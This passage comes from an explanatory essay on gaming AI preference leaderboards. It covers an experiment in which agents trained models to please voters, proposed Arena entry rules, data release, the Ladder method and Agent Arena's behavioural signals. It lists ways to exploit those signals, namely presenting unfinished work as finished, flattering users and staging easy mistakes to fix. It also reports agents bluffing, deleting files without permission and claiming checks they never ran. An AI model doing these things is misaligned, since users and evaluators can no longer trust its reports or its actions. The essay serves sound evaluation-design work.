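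The agents noticed real faults, such as incomplete answers and needless refusals, but they also noticed what kind of presentation voters liked. One concluded that length was "the only lever" on votes and trained its model to write longer answers. Another chose among versions of its model using a reward model that, by the agent's own measurement, predicted votes about as well as length alone. Half of the ten models wrote longer answers in the second round.

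The estimated weight of length in the votes rose from 0.17 (95% interval −0.04 to 0.37) to 0.39 (0.24 to 0.56). The intervals overlap, so the rise could be chance. The voters and questions also differed between rounds. The weight describes how voters reacted to length, not how much the models wrote, so its rise is not clear evidence of a feedback loop.

Some of the weight may also have moved from one feature to another. The weights of length, lists, headers and bold text added up to 0.68 in the first round and 0.73 in the second, so voters' overall taste for long, formatted answers hardly changed.

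Most of the models became more popular relative to NVIDIA Instruct, NVIDIA's chat version of the same base model, which took part unchanged in both rounds. With style control, eight of the ten models moved closer to NVIDIA Instruct's score, and the median improvement across all ten was 28 points.

The model trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash improved the most, and its typical answer grew from 61 tokens to 508. It gained 305 points on NVIDIA Instruct without style control and 172 with it. Style control therefore removes 133 points as the effect of length and formatting, but many of the original answers were too short to be useful, so making them longer was a real improvement. A model could also improve without writing longer answers. The one trained by Step 5 Preview gained 98 points with style control while its answers stayed about the same length.

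Gains with voters had no clear relation to gains on benchmarks (correlation −0.19). The correlation between the models' benchmark results and their style-controlled ratings fell from 0.72 in the first round to 0.30 in the second. The ranking would become less informative in this way if the agents had pursued taste to different degrees. But with only ten models, the fall could be due to chance. The gap between the best and worst ratings also narrowed from 208 points to 132, which tends to lower a correlation.

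The safety results are also hard to attribute to the votes. The MiniMax-trained model's score for helping with harmful requests rose from 2.6 to 24.5 on a scale of 0 to 100, but this was the one model whose agent did not train on its battles. The DeepSeek-trained model's score fell from 12.2 to 1.2. All ten agents had three more days of training, which might have made their models more popular even without the votes. To isolate the effect of the votes, the researchers would have had to withhold them from some agents.

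### Whether fresh votes solve the problem

The Arena's main reply to its critics is that people keep voting on new prompts. A model can't memorize votes that nobody has cast yet, a variant that scored well by luck loses its advantage as new votes come in, and a model that exploits a reward model's errors will lose to one that people like better. LMArena concluded in 2025 that any sizeable gain in score "has to come from substantial model improvements".

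A model that keeps a high score through thousands of new battles gives answers that Arena voters like, and a fixed test can't offer comparable assurance once its questions have leaked. But new voters who share the old voters' tastes will reward the same padding or praise, so new votes make the estimate of q + t more precise without showing how much of it is q.

Fresh votes also help developers train models, for a similar reason. Gao and colleagues calculate that replacing the reward model k times during reinforcement learning, each time with one trained on new feedback, adds βd ln k to the true reward. With β = 0.1, d = 5 and k = 4, the gain is about 0.7. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same after each replacement. The gain comes from correcting the reward model where its scores don't match people's preferences. If people prefer a flattering answer, a reward model trained on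 their new feedback will score that answer higher too.

Someone who wants enjoyable conversation could reasonably say that an assistant's job is to give people what they like, which makes t part of quality. For that person, the ranking may be a good guide. But a tenant who wants to know whether withholding rent could lead to eviction needs the model that gets the law right, and a higher Arena score is a weaker guide to legal accuracy if some developers have worked harder than others to please voters.

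## Designing a preference leaderboard that resists being trained against

A leaderboard's operator can limit how much developers learn about what voters like and how far that knowledge raises their rank, but can't stop them from learning it altogether. Developers can gain by choosing among private variants, by training on prompts or by training on votes, and a rule against one of these often doesn't prevent the others. Most rules also have drawbacks, such as less privacy for users or less early information about new models.

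### Rules for entering a model

Singh and colleagues made five recommendations to the Arena in 2025. Arena included some of them in its policy of 30 April 2026, along with two rules that were not on their list:

| Rule | Proposed by Singh and colleagues | In Arena's April 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Publish every tested score | Yes, including private variants | Only for models that are already public |
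| Cap private variants | Yes, for example at three at a time | No stated number |
| Require the tested model to be the released one | No | Yes, with written confirmation for early releases |
| Wait for votes cast after release | No | The score stays "preliminary" until enough arrive |
| List all retired models | Yes | Yes |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary and open models | Yes | No |
| Favour the least certain match-ups | Yes | No, new and leading models appear more often |

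If the Arena published the score of every variant tested, a developer could still release its most popular one, but readers would know how many it had tried. They could then adjust for luck in the top score, though they still could not tell how much of the remaining lead came from appealing to voters' tastes.

The drawback is that rivals would see how a company's unfinished models performed. Some companies would probably move their tests elsewhere. OpenAI could do this easily because it collects comparisons in ChatGPT. Under the current policy, a developer gets the results for an unreleased model privately and can withdraw the model at any time. Once the Arena starts testing a public model, the developer can't stop the test or hide the score.

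Capping the number of variants a developer can test would reduce how much it gains by choosing the best one. If the variants differ mainly in tone, the best of 27 might score 32 points above average, but the best of 3 only about 13. In both cases, most of the gain would come from voters' taste.

The wording of the cap matters, though. Singh and colleagues suggest a limit of three variants at once in one place and a limit per model launch in another. A developer limited to three at once can still test 27 over nine rounds, so only the per-launch limit guarantees the smaller gain. Singh and colleagues want the limit to apply to a whole company because outsiders can't check which model a company is running on its own servers. A cap also limits how many prompts a developer collects, but a cap of three doesn't reduce that by much. When the researchers went from one variant to three, their share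 of prompts more than tripled.

Arena requires the tested model to be the released one, which addresses what Meta did with Llama 4 Maverick. To put an unreleased model on the leaderboard, a developer must now confirm in writing that it will release the same model, and publicly promise to do so within two weeks of the score. If the released model differs, Arena removes the entry until it can test the public version.

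Requiring developers to release the same model they enter on the leaderboard makes the score more useful to readers, but a developer can still tune that model for voters before releasing it. The rule might even spread arena voters' tastes, since a company that wants a voter-pleasing model on the leaderboard now has to give its customers the same one.

Developers may also choose the system prompt their model uses on the Arena, and the policy doesn't require them to use the same one in their own products. A system prompt can change the length and tone of answers without any training. It probably gains less than the personalized instructions Fradkin and colleagues tested, because one prompt has to suit all voters.

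Waiting for votes cast after release removes luck from a model's score, provided that the earlier votes stop counting. Suppose a variant's first 3,000 votes put its score 11 points too high, and the next 3,000 are accurate on average. If Arena pools them, the score is still about 5 points too high. The policy doesn't specify whether Arena drops the earlier votes once a score is no longer preliminary. Arena did something similar at least once, in July 2026, when it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onward. Dropping the earlier votes means waiting longer for a reliable score.

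The choice of match-ups affects how many prompts each developer receives. Singh and colleagues want the Arena to use a rule that its founders proposed in 2024, which gives each pair of models a weight:

weight = √(v/n) − √(v/(n + 1))

Here n is the number of battles between the two models, and v is the estimated variance of their results. The weight measures how much one more battle would reduce the uncertainty. If v is the same, a pair with 100 battles gets about 1,000 times the weight of a pair with 10,000. A leading model would therefore receive fewer extra prompts once its score was well established. Scale AI only approximates this rule in SEAL Showdown, because one of the two models is always the one the user is already talking to. The drawback for the Arena is that users would encounter its best models less often.

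Publishing every variant would also fill the leaderboard with near-copies, which can change other models' positions under the Bradley–Terry model. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* describes an alternative that gives each model a probability instead of a score. The method sets the probabilities so that a model drawn with them should win at least half of its battles against any opponent. Adding copies that are no better than the original leaves every other model's probability unchanged.

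However, this method doesn't stop developers from searching for a variant that voters prefer, because such a variant is more than a copy. It also gives up a simple ranking. When the researchers grouped arena votes by language and looked for the best guarantee in every group, the method spread the probability over four models instead of naming one winner. That could be an advantage, because a developer gains less from a lead of a few points when several models share first place.

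### Releasing all the data

*How to Fix the Chatbot Arena?* (Dominguez-Olmedo, 2025) argues that limits on data would not make the competition fair. Companies with large collections would keep them, those with more models on the site would still collect data faster, and rich companies can buy human judgments elsewhere. Dominguez-Olmedo therefore wants the Arena to release all its data, so that every developer can train on the same votes and private collections add little.

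The argument depends on distinguishing training on a test's questions from training on its task. Training on the questions is cheating, like seeing an exam paper in advance. Training on the task is more like practising similar questions, which isn't cheating but can still distort a comparison if some students get much more practice than others.

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared older and newer language models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Newer models scored higher than older ones pretrained with the same amount of computing power. After the researchers fine-tuned every model on the same data for this kind of task, old and new models showed the same relationship between computing power and score. The newer models' apparent advantage had therefore come from practice on this kind of task. Models also began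 to do well at a much smaller size than before the fine-tuning, so practice explained part of an ability that had seemed to emerge only in large models.

Later work turned this into a general method called train-before-test. According to *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026), related benchmarks often rank models differently, but the rankings agree much better once every model has trained for the task. The paper itself gets a similar result without a separate training set. Each model learns from one randomly chosen example, then trains on the remaining questions with reinforcement learning. On GSM8K and MathQA, two math problem sets, the models' order became much more consistent.

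The Arena could not easily do this itself. Companies would have to let it fine-tune their private models, and it would then be ranking fine-tuned versions that nobody can use. Releasing the data leaves the training to developers.

Releasing the votes is a weaker remedy than the one in the experiments, where every model received the same training. After a release, one company might train heavily on the votes while another ignored them because its customers want short, plain answers. The ranking would still favour the first company, even though both had access to the data. Practice on exam questions such as those in MMLU helps a model use knowledge it already has, but training on votes can also teach it to pad its answers and flatter users.

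The claim that private collections would add little has some support from Aouad and colleagues' formula, by which a developer with all the votes could gain only about 20% more than one with the public battles. But the formula also suggests that outsiders can already get most of the benefit, so a full release would change less than Dominguez-Olmedo hopes. The main advantage of a full release might be fresher prompts, which would show small developers what users have started to ask.

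Privacy is the most serious objection to publishing every conversation. Arena runs software to remove personal data before it shares conversations, but the dates and other details in a letter about unpaid rent can identify a tenant even without a name. Nobody can recall a dataset after thousands of people have downloaded it. Users who knew Arena would publish everything might also stop asking about their health or work, and the ranking would cover even less of what people need from AI.

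A full release would also increase the pressure to optimize models for voters' taste, because every developer could train on the same votes. Dominguez-Olmedo welcomes this, since it would force people to ask how much they should care about the ranking. That may be good for researchers, but users would get assistants that had all learned to please the same voters.

Those assistants might also become more alike, a prediction that follows from training many models toward one average taste. The many users who dislike tables, for instance, would lose out if every model learned the majority's preference. As models became more similar, battles between them would depend more on small details.

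### Limiting feedback

Scale AI takes the opposite approach with SEAL Showdown. It promises not to give outsiders any of the votes behind its ranking, or any similar data from the previous 60 days. This keeps developers from training on the votes used to rank them. But Scale also sells human judgments to AI companies, and it can still sell older ones under this rule. The delay makes the prompts less fresh, though voters' taste for long, formatted answers probably changes little in two months. Developers can also still record the prompts sent to models on their own servers.

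An operator can also limit what the scores reveal. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) presents a method for machine-learning contests in which people submit many entries to the same hidden test. Suppose the test has 10,000 yes-or-no questions, and someone submits 400 sets of random answers, reverses every set that scored below 50%, and combines all 400 by majority vote. Because the scores reveal part of the answer key, the combined entry would score about 56% on the test, but it would get only 50% on new questions.

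The Ladder prevents this by reporting less:

1. The organizer scores each new entry on the hidden test.
2. If the entry beats the participant's best reported score by more than a fixed margin, the organizer reports the new score, rounded to a multiple of that margin.
3. Otherwise, the organizer repeats the old score.

With a margin of 2 percentage points, the first set of random answers would get a reported score of about 50%. Another set would have to score above 52% to change the reported score, which happens by chance only about once in 30,000 attempts. The participant therefore almost never learns which guesses did slightly better and can't combine them into a better set.

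Blum and Hardt proved that the error in the best reported score stays below a constant times

(ln(kn) / n)^(1/3)

where n is the number of test questions and k is the number of entries. With 10,000 questions, going from 400 entries to 40,000 raises this limit by only about 9%. If the organizer reports exact scores, the possible error from the majority-vote trick grows roughly with √(k/n), so 100 times as many entries could make it about ten times as large, until it nears the maximum.

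The Arena's votes don't fit the assumptions behind this proof. The Ladder protects a fixed test that many entries reuse, but the Arena keeps collecting new prompts and votes. Its scores also depend on the other models and on the changing mix of users, so a developer's earlier best score isn't a stable standard for judging its next model. Fresh votes already correct for most of the luck the Ladder is meant to control.

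The Ladder also assumes participants learn only their reported scores. Hiding a few points of the score would make little difference to a company that also receives prompts and conversations from its Arena tests.

Even in a perfect version, scores would depend on voters' tastes. The proof guarantees that a reported score is close to what the whole population would give, so a flattering model that the whole population likes would correctly get a high score. A margin of 20 points would also leave many real improvements unreported near the top of the leaderboard, where models are often only a few points apart.

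A rule of reporting only clear improvements would be better suited to AutoEval, which scores models with a fixed reward model, because developers could otherwise test many candidates against the same judge. The rule would slow their search for the judge's weak spots but would not fix them, since the proof covers luck in the choice of questions, not errors in the judge.

### Changing what counts

An operator can also stop rewarding the features that developers exploit. Style control does this for length and formatting, but developers can then exploit tone, or another feature if the Arena controls for tone too. Each added control also risks removing points that a model earned through clear writing, and none stops developers from training on the raw votes.

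In July 2026, Arena added a leaderboard that accounts for factual accuracy as well as preference. This gives developers a better target than bold text, because accuracy makes a model more useful. But depending on how Arena counts errors, a model might also improve its score by making fewer checkable claims.

Agent Arena, which opened on 4 June 2026, goes further and replaces votes with what happens while people work. It ranks models acting as agents, which write files, search the web and run commands for a user. Arena assigns a model to each session at random, so that strong models don't get harder jobs than weak ones. It then compares each model's results with a baseline, usually an even mix of all the models:

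effect of a model = its average result − the baseline's average result

If users confirm success on 70% of one model's tasks and the baseline is 60%, the model's effect is +10 points. Arena calculates this effect for each signal and averages the results, giving more weight to recent sessions. It had plenty of data from the start. In one week it recorded 160,480 tasks, and 17.5% of them involved writing code.

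The first version used five signals, and a developer could raise each of them without making the model work better:

| Signal | What counted in its favour at launch | A way to exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed success | The user's last click on a task was approval | Present unfinished work as finished |
| Praise versus complaint | The user wrote more praise than complaints | Flatter the user |
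| Steerability | The user accepted a fix after correcting the agent | Make easy mistakes, then fix them |
| Bash recovery | The agent needed few commands to recover from an error | Follow an error with a trivial command |
| Tool hallucination | The agent never called a tool that doesn't exist | Avoid unfamiliar tools |

Arena has already found some of this behaviour in agents, and users may approve of it. It found that agents sometimes present incomplete work as complete, which it calls "bluffing", and that agents that push back against users often sound firm but give way under pressure.

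Arena soon revised two of the signals. On 30 September 2026, it began scoring steerability on every turn it could, because the old version had given models more chances to pass when they made more mistakes. On 12 October, it replaced bash recovery with "bash reliability". The old version had counted any successful command after an error as a recovery, even an unrelated one, and had excluded sessions without errors. For the new one, Arena uses a language model to identify failures and counts them per command.

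These changes closed the loopholes in the table for both signals, but an agent can still lower its failure rate per command by running trivial commands, unless Arena discounts them. For example, an agent that fails on 2 of 10 commands has a failure rate of 20%, which falls to 10% if it also runs ten trivial commands that succeed. Revisions also make it harder to follow a model's progress over time, so Arena said it would recalculate old scores with the new definitions.

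Arena updated the signals again on 18 November. Four days later, Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) ranked 69 models on task completion, praise versus complaint, steerability and bash reliability, using more than a million sessions. Claude Fable 5.2 led by 107 points, although Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 8 points higher on task completion. Fable 5.2's lead must therefore have come mostly from the other signals, and a model can raise at least one of them, praise versus complaint, by flattering users.

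Behavioural signals may also be easier to train on than votes. When a user votes in a battle, the developer's server doesn't receive the vote. But an agent has to read the user's replies and the results of its commands to continue. If the model runs on its developer's servers, the developer receives all of this, though not necessarily clicks on the approval button, and can search its own records for praise, corrections and failed commands.

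Training against a leaderboard matters less when its signal is close to what users need. A model that learns to make fewer command errors has improved, whatever its developer's motive. Arena reported a similar case in November 2026, in which it had AI agents use applications and judge them, then trained a model on those judgments alone. The model gained 50 Arena points, which suggests that applications that work better also win more votes.

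The Alignment Index, which Arena launched on 8 October 2026, covers some of the faults that users might not notice or might even reward. It measures unauthorized actions, false attribution and deceptive completion. The first version compared 27 models across 90,000 real sessions. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the highest scorers, and newer generations did better. But even leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or reported checks they had not done.

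The index could discourage bluffing, because an agent that wins approval by falsely claiming success would lose points. But the *Coding Index* doesn't include these three signals, so a company that cares only about its coding rank can ignore the loss.

Developers could train against the Alignment Index as well. An agent could avoid unauthorized actions by asking permission for every small step, which would make it safer but tiresome to use. It could also learn to make false claims that the grader misses. But an agent leaves better evidence than a chatbot does. If it claims to have run a test, Arena can look for the command in the session's record, which a friendly tone doesn't change.
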